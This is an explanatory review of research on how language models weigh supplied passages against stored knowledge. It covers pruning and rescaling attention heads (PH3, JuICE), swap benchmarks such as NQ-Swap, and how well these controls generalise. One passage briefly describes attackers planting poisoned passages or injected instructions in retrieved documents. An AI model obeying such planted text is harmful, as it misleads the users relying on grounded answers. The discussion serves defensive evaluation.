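# Whether controlling a language model's internal use of context can make its grounding dependable

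## Supplied text, stored facts and what dependable grounding requires

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can usually answer "What is the capital of France?" from its training alone. If the sentence "The capital of France is Rome" comes before the question, the model could answer "Paris", which it learned in training, or "Rome", which the supplied text states. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied prompts like this in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, using only countries whose capital the model could name without help.

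A model's parametric memory is the set of facts it can state when given only the question. The name comes from the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model computes. Supplied context is text that a user or a program places in the input for the model to use. When the two give different answers, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Context reliance is how far the answer follows the supplied context rather than parametric memory. Some authors use "knowledge conflict" more broadly. The classification in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also includes passages that contradict each other, and facts that a model states differently when someone rewords the question.

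Supplied context often comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. This lets the model answer from material that is private or newer than its training data. The answer should be grounded, meaning based on the supplied context, so that a reader who checks the passages finds support for it.

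A model should sometimes rely on the supplied text and sometimes on its stored knowledge. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who pastes in a newspaper opinion piece. If the user asks for its main argument, the model should keep to the article, but if the user then asks for criticisms of that argument, the model needs its stored knowledge of the subject, because an opinion piece can make misleading claims in an authoritative tone. This is why there is interest in a control that an operator could set to favor either source.

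### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are almost all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds for each token a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden state. This vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward network (FFN), and both add their output to the vector. If x(ℓ) is a token's hidden state after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) the output of attention and m(ℓ) the output of the FFN, then

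x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

The equation leaves out a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a stable range. Because the layers only add to the hidden state, it works as a channel that they all share. Many papers call it the residual stream.

The attention part consists of attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that researchers still study, has 1,200 of them. A head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It assigns a weight to the current token and to each token before it, with the weights summing to one. It multiplies each token's hidden state by a learned matrix, adds the results in proportion to the weights, and writes the sum into the current token's hidden state. The model predicts its next word from the last token's hidden state, so "Rome" can get from the supplied sentence into the answer only if heads carry it to that token.

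An FFN, by contrast, processes each token separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a key-value memory. The first matrix compares the hidden state with stored patterns (the keys), and for each match the second matrix adds an associated vector (the value). These matrices store much of a model's factual knowledge.

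After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. Because each component adds its output to the hidden state, the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" are each a sum of contributions from individual heads and FFNs. Ferrando and colleagues show how researchers can use this to calculate each component's direct contribution. A component also has indirect effects, because later layers use its output.

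Jin and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to test which parts of a model matter when a passage contradicts parametric memory. They zeroed the output of either the attention blocks or the FFNs, in windows of five layers, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. Zeroing the early FFNs had a large effect, and zeroing the late ones had almost none. At the last token, the attention blocks in the middle and late layers were crucial. They suggest that early FFNs enrich the tokens of the question and passage with related information, and that late attention heads then extract an answer, some from parametric memory ("memory heads") and some from the supplied context ("context heads"). GPT-J showed similar trends. Both models are old and small, and the passages were one sentence long.

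### Changing a model while it runs

An intervention changes these internal values during a run without changing the weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the main operations as short formulas in their survey of such methods, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. Let o be the output of a component, such as one head, and õ the value the experimenter puts in its place.

- To remove the component, set õ = 0, or set õ to the component's average output over many inputs.
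- To scale it, set õ = αo. A factor α above 1 strengthens the component's effect and a factor between 0 and 1 weakens it.
- To patch it, set õ to the output that the same component produced on a different input.
- To steer, add a vector: õ = o + αv, where v is a direction that stands for some property and α sets the strength. The usual target is the hidden state itself. A common way to obtain v is to average the hidden states over prompts that show the property, average them again over prompts that show its opposite, and subtract.

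Patching is the least obvious of these. Minder and colleagues take two prompts that contain the false statement that London is the capital of France and ask for the capital. One prompt includes the line "Ignore the context", which makes Paris the right answer, and the other includes "Only listen to the context", which makes London the right answer. They run the first prompt, save the outputs of the attention parts at the last token, and insert some of them into the run on the second. If the model now answers "Paris", the inserted values carried the effect of the instruction, since nothing else differed between the prompts. Used this way, patching is a diagnostic, but it becomes a control when an operator uses it to get the answer they want.

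Prompting changes only the model's input. Fine-tuning trains the model further on selected examples, which changes its weights for all later questions. An intervention lasts as long as the operator keeps it on. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers using a company's web interface normally don't have.

Any intervention also has to work better than prompting, which is easier. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence in front of each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. For 100 questions from the same source, the prompt then included three plain English sentences that told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The rates fell to 7.6%, 6.1% and 11.8%, a very large effect. The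 instructions had far less effect on two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, whose rates fell to 50.6% and 70.8%. This is a single-author preprint with artificial sentences, mostly about who directed or wrote what, so the exact figures may not carry over to real documents.

### Testing context reliance by swapping the answer

To measure how much a model relies on context, researchers need passages that contradict the facts it has stored. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to produce them in bulk. Software picks out questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. For example, the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" comes with a passage stating that the United States declared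 war on Germany in April 1917. The software replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan", and "Taiwan" is then scored as the correct answer.

Applied to Natural Questions, a collection of real queries to Google with answers from Wikipedia, the method yields the test set NQ-Swap, which has about 4,000 items by the count in *AdaCAD* (2024). Longpre and colleagues looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly before the swap. With p(o) for the share on which it still gave the original answer and p(s) for the share on which it gave the substitute, they defined a memorization ratio,

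M = p(o) / (p(o) + p(s)).

A low ratio means high context reliance, but it does not mean that the model read the passage well. The formula excludes answers that match neither the original nor the substitute, and such answers were common in 2021.

Some of the altered passages are flawed. When the researchers graded samples of 80 to 100 items by hand, 84% of the passages altered by the same-type swap were grammatical, and a human reader picked out the intended answer in 82%. For unaltered passages, the figures were 98% and 91%. One altered passage gives "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", and another describes a river called His Airness. Jeripity Venkata argues that clumsy swaps explain part of the resistance early studies found, because the rest of the passage still fits the old answer and is therefore evidence against the new one, whereas a fluently written false passage contains no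 such evidence.

The 2021 results are out of date. The models tested then seldom gave the substitute answer more than half the time, but more recent models mostly favour it. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had models write short texts from true and deliberately false data records about Czech and Slovak subjects. They had expected the false records to cause noticeably more departures from the data, but faithfulness to the false records was only 0.05 lower than to the true ones on a scale from 1 to 5.

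A high score on swapped passages is therefore only limited evidence of dependable grounding. The test counts "Taiwan" as correct, and a model that repeated whatever it was shown would pass. In May 2024 a search engine told people to put glue in their pizza sauce and to eat a rock every day. Both answers would count as correct under NQ-Swap's scoring rule because, as *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) points out, they were faithful to retrieved pages, the first to a joke in a forum thread and the second to a satirical article.

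*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) scores responses against the true answer and counts how often a model adopts a false one planted in the passage. When the prompt allowed GPT-5.1 to use both the passage and its stored knowledge, it adopted the false answer on 42.7% of questions about events from before its training data ended. Adoption rose to 74.8% under a second prompt, which told the model to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from the passage or abstain. A swap test would record that rise as a 32-point improvement. When the passage was true, the second prompt lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer.

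### Five tests of dependability

Controlling how much a language model relies on supplied text can work in a demonstration and still be a poor basis for a real system. Five tests determine whether it is dependable.

1. The control works on nearly every case. An average over easy questions can hide a lot, so Minder and colleagues use pair accuracy: a question and its passage count as correct only if the model gives the passage's answer when told to follow the passage and the stored answer when told to ignore it. A model that always copies the passage is right half the time by ordinary counting and has a pair accuracy of zero. Cases in which the passage does not contain the answer belong here as well, since a grounded model should then abstain. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave 39 models the same questions with a sufficient passage and with one that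 lacked the key information. Most erred towards answering. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered anyway on 33% of the insufficient passages and wrongly abstained on 8% of the sufficient ones. For Qwen3.6-27B, switching on its step-by-step reasoning mode doubled the unsupported answers, from 28% to 57%.

2. It works for new subjects, wordings and models. A head or direction that a researcher finds with questions about capital cities may have to do with capital cities, or with the phrasing of the prompt. Jin and colleagues accordingly checked their method on official languages, on longer passages and on other model families. Small changes of format can matter a good deal. Jeripity Venkata found that GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence 98% of the time when the prompt merely reminded it of its earlier answer, and 84% when that answer stood in the conversation as the model's own previous turn.

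3. It leaves other abilities intact. Components often have several roles, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues warn that removing or scaling one of them can then degrade behaviour that nobody meant to touch. They describe an experiment in which a patch that made a patient male in a clinical text changed "Ms." to "Mr." and also changed the model's verdict on the patient's risk of depression from yes to no. A control over context reliance needs checking on tasks that have nothing to do with conflicting passages.

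4. It does not make the model accept false text. This has to be measured against the real-world answer, with true and false passages for the same questions. Pham Van and Tran ran thirteen existing methods in this way, scoring each by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that follow the context, or leave the choice to the model, scored between 64 and 72 on right contexts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. Methods that put parametric memory first avoided that loss and gave up much of what the right contexts had to offer. No method did well on both, so a control that only turns context reliance up will fail this test however precisely it works.

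5. It holds against someone who is trying to defeat it. An attacker may plant a poisoned passage, a false text written so that the system retrieves it, or hide an injected instruction in a document, a command that the user never gave. Error rates on ordinary test questions are a weak guide here, because an attacker can look for the cases that fail. A control that holds for 99 phrasings out of 100 offers little protection against a person who can try all hundred.

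## Pruning or scaling attention heads, and why a head's role changes

If some attention heads copy answers from the supplied context and others recall them from parametric memory, an operator should be able to control how much a model relies on context by switching off one group. In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick rescaled individual heads to make a model follow its context more often. The next year, Jin and colleagues developed the idea into a method called PH3 ("Pruning Head via Path Patching"), which removes dozens of heads at once and can increase a model's reliance on either its context or its memory.

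### How PH3 finds the heads to remove

The researchers first traced where GPT-2 XL gets its answer. They blocked the last token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time, in windows of nine layers, and measured how the probability of the answer changed. In the early and middle layers, the last token receives information from the question, first about the relation ("capital of") and then about the subject ("France"). In later layers, it receives information from the supplied sentence. For example, when the model answers "Paris" although the sentence names Rome, blocking attention to "Rome" makes "Paris" more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the same sentence makes it less likely. The stored fact therefore reaches the last token partly through the country's name, and the sentence's contradictory claim reaches it through the word "Rome".

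To find the heads that do this copying, Jin and colleagues used path patching, a stricter form of the patching described earlier that isolates one head by holding all the others fixed. For the context answer, the method has three steps.

1. Run the model on the normal prompt, "The capital of France is Rome" and then the question, and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, with a placeholder for an unknown word instead of "Rome", and save every output again.
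3. Run the normal prompt once more with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

Let a_c be the context answer and a_m the memory answer. With P for probabilities on the normal prompt and P′ for those in step 3, the head's score, averaged over many prompts, is

S_c = [P(a_c) − P(a_m)] − [P′(a_c) − P′(a_m)].

The score is positive if the head's use of the word "Rome" pushed the model towards answering "Rome", and negative if it pushed the other way. A second score, S_m, is calculated in the same way for the memory answer, except that the placeholder replaces "France" and the two answers trade places in the formula.

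PH3 makes a model rely more on context by zeroing the k% of heads with the lowest S_c, and more on memory by zeroing the k% with the lowest S_m. The researchers tried values of k between 1 and 15 on 200 development questions and found that 5, which is 60 heads in GPT-2 XL, usually worked well.

They tested eight models on World Capital, their set of capital-city questions. The models had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, and the newest dated from 2023. Without intervention, the models gave the memory answer 49.7% of the time on average. PH3 raised this to 93.7% when used to favor memory, and raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8% when used to favor context.

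Prompting did badly compared with PH3. When the prompt told LLaMA2-13B to rely on its internal memory, its use of memory fell from 60.6% to 0.4%. But most of these models weren't trained to follow instructions, so this comparison is weak evidence about current ones. Jeripity Venkata's experiment showed that recent commercial models respond far better to such a prompt.

The gains were also much smaller on realistic input. Jin and colleagues gave three of the models 1,000 Natural Questions items, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. Pruning 3% of the heads raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 52.2% in GPT-2 XL, from 54.8% to 58.6% in GPT-J and from 51.4% to 55.4% in OPT-2.7B, an average gain of 4.8 points. The paper reports an average of 6.2 points, but that matches its figures for pruning combined with a prompt. The prompt alone raised the share by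 2.4 points.

One of their experiments hinted that changing the prompt can complicate matters by changing how the model reaches the same answer. When the prompt contained both a sentence naming Paris and a sentence naming Rome, GPT-2 XL still gave the memorized answer, "Paris", 97.6% of the time, but it copied the word from the prompt and no longer extracted the fact from the country's name.

### The same heads under a longer passage

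Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether a head keeps its role when the passage changes. They had the model complete factual statements on six subjects, such as capitals, book authors and company headquarters, in three versions. The first version is the statement alone. The second puts one false sentence before it, as in the PH3 experiments. The third puts a false paragraph before it, such as one stating that LeBron James plays tennis and praising his dominance of the sport. Gemma-2b, a small Google model, completed 78.1% of the statements correctly without a passage, 11.3% after a false sentence and 0.2% after a false paragraph.

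On the capital-city questions, the researchers removed Gemma's heads one at a time and picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer when the context was a false sentence. They then removed the same four when the context was a false paragraph. The table gives the change in probability for each answer.

| Head removed (layer, number) | Context answer, after sentence | Context answer, after paragraph | Memory answer, after sentence | Memory answer, after paragraph |
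|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

For two of the four, the effect reversed. An operator who removed head 9, 3 to make the model follow its context would get the opposite result as soon as the passage was longer and better written. (Li and colleagues call these four "context heads" because removing them favours the context. Under PH3's definition they would be closer to memory heads. The reversal is the same under either name.)

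Four heads in one small model are limited evidence. The researchers also zeroed whole attention blocks and FFNs, layer by layer. Without a passage, almost every removal made the memory answer less likely, and after a false paragraph, almost every removal made it more likely. Some of that contrast is expected, because removing a component can hardly raise a probability that is already high or lower one that is already close to zero. The individual heads are better evidence, since after the false paragraph two of them still raised the probability of the context answer while the other two lowered it.

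Removing several heads together caused a second problem. The researchers removed heads one at a time on a small sample and ranked them by how much each removal helped Gemma give the memory answer after a false paragraph. On the remaining questions, the probability of that answer was 0.03 with no intervention, 0.12 with the top head removed, 0.24 with the top three removed and 0.14 with the top ten removed. PH3 uses this kind of ranking to choose which heads to prune. *Memory vs. Context?*, in its review of this work, takes the reversals to mean that changing a single head may not reliably move a model towards either source.

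### Selecting heads more strictly and running the model twice

Li and colleagues responded with JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", which starts by selecting heads more strictly. The operator takes four example questions, each in all three versions, scales one head's output at a time up or down by several factors, and records how the probability of the desired answer changes. The operator drops any head that does harm in one version, however much it helps in the others, and keeps those with the highest total scores, five in a smaller model or ten in a larger one. Heads to strengthen and heads to weaken go on separate lists.

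Each question then goes through the model twice. The first run is normal, and the program saves the output of each selected head, o₁. In the second run the same head computes an output o₂, and the program replaces it with

o₂ + βo₁,

where β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. A separate set of validation questions determines the values of β, so the method needs more labelled data than the four examples suggest.

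If β is −1 and nothing earlier in the model has changed, o₂ equals o₁ and the result is zero, as in pruning. The two methods differ only when an intervention on an earlier head has changed a later head's input. Pruning then discards the later head's new output, while JuICE subtracts the head's output in the normal run and keeps the difference.

### Why removing one head changes the next

To explain why this difference matters, Li and colleagues analysed a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, no FFNs and two tasks. In the factual task, a sequence contains a subject s among filler tokens and ends with a query token q, and the model must produce G(s), the stored fact about s. In the copying task, q appears early in the sequence with a token b right after it, and when q appears again at the end, the model must produce b. A sequence that contains both s and the earlier pair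 "q b" creates a knowledge conflict, with G(s) as the memory answer and b as the context answer.

The first head adds to each position a copy of the token before it, so the position of b also holds a record of q. The second head works at the final q. It looks for a position that holds a record of q, with strength C₁, and for a subject, with strength C₂. It then writes b into the output with strength C₃, and G(s) with strength C₄. In a sequence of T tokens the two answers get the scores

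- b: C₃e^C₁ / Z
- G(s): C₄e^C₂ / Z

where Z = e^C₁ + e^C₂ + T − 2. The second head serves both sources at once, and the larger score wins.

Removing the first head also removes the record of q, so the position of b now gets no more attention than a filler token. The scores become C₃/Z′ for b and C₄e^C₂/Z′ for G(s), with Z′ = e^C₂ + T − 1. For example, let e^C₁ = 100, e^C₂ = 20, C₃ = C₄ = 1 and T = 12. In the intact model, b scores 0.77 and G(s) scores 0.15, so the model copies from its context. Without the first head, b scores 0.03 and G(s) scores 0.65, so the second head now works as a memory head although its weights have not changed.

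Both heads look like context heads when tested one at a time, so a method that ranks single heads would prune both. The model would then have no information about either answer and could only guess. JuICE with β = −1 removes the first head and subtracts the output that the second head produced in the normal run. This leaves b with 0.03 − 0.77 = −0.74 and G(s) with 0.65 − 0.15 = +0.50, so the model gives the memory answer.

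The researchers also prove that ordinary training on the two tasks produces a second head of this kind, under simplifying assumptions that include the first head having already learned its part. Training on text that rewards both recall and copying is therefore likely to produce shared heads. The model supports the second run less strongly, because removing only the first head would also have produced the memory answer. An operator who knew which heads to leave alone could therefore manage with one run. Similarly, removing three heads in Gemma worked better than removing ten.

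### Results when the model should ignore the passage

Li and colleagues compared the methods on their six subjects but selected the heads using only capital cities. An answer counts as correct if it is true in the real world. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two of the six models. "JuICE, one run" uses the same selected heads but scales their outputs directly in a single run.

| Model and method | No passage | False sentence | False paragraph |
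|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, unaided | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Prompt | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| JuICE, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B, unaided | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Prompt | 78.7 | 70.1 | 3.7 |
| PH3 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
| JuICE, one run | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| JuICE | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

With JuICE, a false paragraph lowers Gemma's accuracy by about six points and doesn't lower LLaMA3's. This is a strong result, since both models were almost always wrong without help. The second run accounts for 21 points in Gemma and 11 in LLaMA3, though in LLaMA3 one run produces most of the lead over PH3. PH3 selects its heads on one-sentence conflicts, and it remains competitive on those in the larger models. It scored 82.0% against JuICE's 82.5% in LLaMA2-7B, and 78.4% against 77.5% in Olmo-7b.

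These averages hide some near-total failures. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, named the right company headquarters 35.8% of the time without a passage. After a false paragraph, it did so only 2.1% of the time, even with JuICE. When the researchers drew prompts at random from several paraphrased templates, LLaMA3's accuracy with JuICE after a false paragraph fell from 84.7% to 70.7%, and on athletes' sports it fell from 95.9% to 63.3%. They describe JuICE as highly robust to paraphrase, and 70.7% is far above the 1.6% the model reached without it on these prompts, but a method that loses 14 points when prompts are reworded is still not dependable.

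The experiment also used only false passages, so ignoring the passage was always right. An operator who left this setting on while the system retrieved true passages about recent events would presumably lose the information in them. Li and colleagues leave the choice of source to the user, and JuICE has no way to detect which passages are true.

### Results when the model should follow the passage

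For the opposite direction, they used NQ-Swap, where the substituted answer counts as correct. They added a comparison with context-aware decoding (CAD), which computes next-word probabilities with and without the passage and exaggerates the difference between them. CAD does not change the model's internal activity. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Unaided | Prompt | CAD | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
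| Gemma-2b | 38.7 | 40.9 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 24.5 | 39.6 | 29.8 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 25.3 | 35.3 |
| Olmo-7b | 17.1 | 11.2 | 41.0 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Phi-2 | 24.8 | 22.7 | 41.1 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| StableLM2-1.6b | 10.4 | 11.3 | 37.0 | 11.5 | 13.0 |

These results are much weaker. With JuICE, LLaMA3 gave the passage's answer in about a third of cases, less than two percentage points more often than with a simple instruction. CAD did much better than JuICE on three of the six models. The scoring requires an exact match, so the true rates may be somewhat higher for every method, but this doesn't improve JuICE's results relative to the others.

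JuICE looks better when averaged over five tests, scoring 66.8% with LLaMA3 against 51.2% for CAD. Much of that lead comes from a task in which the model must end a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word. JuICE raised LLaMA3's score on this task from 24.5% to 75.4%, but the researchers had also used the task to select the heads. NQ-Swap is the closer test of grounding in retrieved documents, and JuICE does not dependably make a model follow its passage on that test.

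### Side effects and heads that serve both sources

Pruning can also damage the ability it is meant to protect. When PH3 removed heads from Gemma-2b to favour memory, accuracy without any passage fell from 78.1% to 61.2%, and for book authors it fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. The damage depends on the model, as LLaMA2-7B lost only two points and LLaMA3-8B gained two. With JuICE, average accuracy without a passage fell by no more than 0.3 points in any of the six models, and in StableLM2 it rose by almost ten.

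*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed study of the heads, suggests a reason for the damage. The researchers traced each answer's score back through three instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to estimate how much every head had contributed. They ranked the heads by their contribution when an altered passage supplied the answer, minus their contribution when the model answered correctly with no passage. They called the top 100 heads "in-context heads" and the bottom 100 "parametric heads".

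As expected, removing the in-context heads made the models return to the original answers on NQ-Swap much more often, and removing the parametric heads made them follow the altered passages more closely. The basic idea behind PH3 therefore holds for newer models too. But removing the in-context heads also lowered accuracy on questions that came without a passage.

Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some in-context heads process the question, and they tested this on short biographies. They recorded the outputs of 40 such "task heads" while the model handled a question about one person, then inserted those outputs at the end of another person's biography, with no question in the prompt. Llama 3.1 answered the missing question correctly 94.75% of the time, compared with 18% when the outputs came from random heads. Other in-context heads, called retrieval heads, copy words from the text.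 When the researchers hid the title of a famous poem in a biography and increased these heads' attention to it, the model reproduced the title 93.45% of the time, compared with 15.94% with random heads.

Removing every head that looks like a context head can therefore stop the model from understanding the question as well as from using the unwanted passage. That would explain PH3's losses in Gemma, although nobody has checked those heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues also found heads in the middle of their ranking that specialise in neither source, so any dividing line between the two groups is partly arbitrary.

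How much pruning or scaling heads harms other abilities is still largely unknown. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they prune may have other functions, such as connecting distant parts of a text, and that they did not study the effects of removing them. The JuICE experiments measured ordinary performance only on short factual statements, the same kind of prompt used to select the heads. Neither study tested summarising, reasoning or long conversations.

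### Newer evidence on combined removals and changing roles

Removing more heads can work better than removing a few. Zheng and Shi (2026) showed this with LLaMA-3.1-8B in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They put a true but irrelevant sentence before an unfinished one, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence makes "Tokyo" more likely, which reduces the lead of the correct answer, "Beijing". They gave every head a learnable on-off switch and trained all the switches together to restore that lead. On average, turning off the top 20 heads recovered 21% of the lost lead, turning off 40 recovered 72%, and turning off 80 recovered 146%, which put the correct answer further ahead than it was without the distracting sentence.

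This qualifies the drop from 0.24 to 0.14 that Li and colleagues observed in Gemma. They ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, whereas a search that trains all the switches together can account for how one removal changes the effect of another. That is probably why the effects accumulated here, but the experiments differ in other ways. For instance, the sentence about Japan doesn't contradict anything in the model's memory, and the model is larger.

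*The Intrusion Pathway (2026)* independently supports the idea that a head's contribution depends on the rest of the prompt. It studies heads that attend to the question when the prompt contains nothing else. Adding irrelevant text draws part of their attention away, and their support for the right answer drops. Restoring the outputs these heads produced without the added text raised the right answer's score more than the same repair on comparable heads did. Like JuICE, the repair needs a second run. It also requires knowing which text is irrelevant, and an operator who knew that could delete the text instead.

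It is less certain whether clearly separated heads exist outside artificial tests. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied contradictions within parametric memory. They trained four models, among them Qwen3-4B, on biographies of invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed on one fact. They repeated the experiment with real-world facts. Patching in the output of one attention layer from a twin model, trained without the contradictions, switched Qwen's answer in up to 58.6% of the invented cases and 27.4% of the real ones. Intervening on selected heads worked better than intervening on whole layers, but the methods as a group were much less effective on real facts. Heads specific to one of the two competing facts were also far more common in the invented cases.

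These contradictions involve no supplied context, so the result applies to PH3 and JuICE only by analogy. But both methods get their best results on artificial conflicts, where a template or another language model wrote the false text. On NQ-Swap, which uses real questions and passages from Wikipedia, JuICE's advantage over simpler methods mostly disappears.

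## Whether components found in one setting work in another

PH3 and JuICE both select their heads on questions about capital cities, but an operator will want to use them on questions about any subject. That works only if a head keeps its role when the wording, the subject or the model changes. One closely studied result comes from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which reported that two attention heads in GPT-2 small strongly influence whether the model repeats a false statement. Two other teams have since repeated and varied the experiments.

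### Two heads that suppress copying

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads. Ortu and colleagues gave it 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and checked whether it continued with "Google" or "Apple". It continued with the false answer in 96% of cases.

To find the heads responsible, they converted each head's output at the last token straight into word scores, a technique known as the logit lens. For each head they calculated

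d = z(false answer) − z(true answer),

where z is the amount the head adds to a word's score. A positive d means that the head favours copying the false word. Two heads had strongly negative values: head 7 in layer 10 supplied 33% of all the negative contributions in the model, and head 10 in layer 11 supplied 37%.

The researchers then strengthened these two heads. In each, they multiplied the last token's attention weight on the false word by a factor α and left the other weights unchanged. With α = 5, the true answer beat the false one in 50% of cases, up from 4%. In Pythia 6.9B, a larger model with 1,024 heads, the same change to three heads raised the figure from 30% to 50%.

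Paying more attention to "Google" produces more answers of "Apple" because these heads lower the score of the false word they attend to. The first head contributes −1.13 to that score and the second −1.05. If nearly all of that comes from the attention to the false word, setting α = 5 changes the contributions to about −5.7 and −5.3. This lowers the score of "Google" without recalling who made the iPhone, so the model answers "Apple" if that was already the runner-up and can answer with some other word if it wasn't.

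Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether the heads suppress only false words or copying in general. They replaced the false statement in the prompt with a true one: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening a head that suppressed only falsehoods would not reduce accuracy here. But when they strengthened the two heads in GPT-2 small, the share of correct answers fell below 90% with α = 5 and below 70% with α = 10. Pythia's accuracy also fell below 70% with α = 10, and its wrong answers were mostly filler words such as "the" and "also".

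An operator who strengthened these heads to protect a model from false passages would also make it worse at using true ones, because the heads respond to repetition regardless of whether a passage is true.

### The reproduction and the effect of wording

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, first checked the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only facts that the model could state without the false sentence, but the true answer was the model's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts in the GPT-2 set. In the Pythia set, it was the top prediction for 9,137.

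Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the prompts and filtered them again for each model, keeping those where the model knew the fact and gave one of the two answers after the false sentence. The main result held. On 6,098 prompts, strengthening the same two heads in GPT-2 small raised the share of true answers from 5.0% to 46.1%. They also confirmed that a small number of specialised heads have most of the influence in both GPT-2 small and Pythia. Campregher and colleagues got similar results and found that strengthening randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small did not have this effect. Both teams worked at the University of Amsterdam and share an author, so the reproductions are not fully independent.

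The size of the effect depended on the first word of the prompt. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with five alternatives and changed nothing else. The table shows the percentage of answers that were true, counting only answers that were either the true or the false word.

| Opening | GPT-2 small unaided | Two heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Validate | 6.3 | 50.2 |
| Assess | 6.4 | 49.1 |
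| Redefine | 5.0 | 46.1 |
| Verify | 4.3 | 42.7 |
| Fact Check | 3.4 | 32.1 |
| Review | 1.9 | 30.8 |

The intervention helped with every opening, but much more with some than with others. GPT-2 small was more likely to repeat the false statement with "Fact Check", which a person would take as a warning, than with "Redefine".

The differences were larger when Campregher and colleagues varied the sentences themselves. With the original wording and α = 5, GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 50% of the 10,000 prompts. It did so for 77% when the false statement took the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" and the unfinished sentence kept its usual form, but for only 30% when both sentences used the pattern "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by".

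The best strength also changed with the wording. α = 10 gave the most true answers when the two sentences had the same structure, but α = 5 did better when their structures differed. With α = 100, GPT-2 small almost never gave the true answer, whatever the structure. To set the strength properly, an operator would therefore have to know how each passage is phrased, and retrieved passages vary widely in phrasing.

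### Asking a question instead

Dotsinski and colleagues also tried rewriting the second sentence as a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small then gave the true answer to 49.8% of the prompts without any intervention. They conclude that the rewording is about as effective in this model as strengthening the heads.

However, the two figures come from different sets of prompts. For the question format, the researchers filtered the facts a second time, keeping only those that the model also got right as questions, and added new prompts from another version of the source data. The resulting 4,329 prompts probably contain a larger share of facts that GPT-2 small recalls easily. The sentence experiment by Campregher and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it used the same 10,000 facts throughout. In that experiment, changing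 only the form of the false statement raised the share of true answers from 4% to 22%. Wording clearly has a strong effect by itself, but perhaps a smaller one than 49.8% suggests.

Combining the question with the intervention appears to work extremely well, since the paper reports 94% true answers. That figure leaves out every prompt on which GPT-2 small gave neither answer. The full counts are less impressive:

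| Answer to the question | Unaided | Two heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| False | 2,171 | 175 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,403 |

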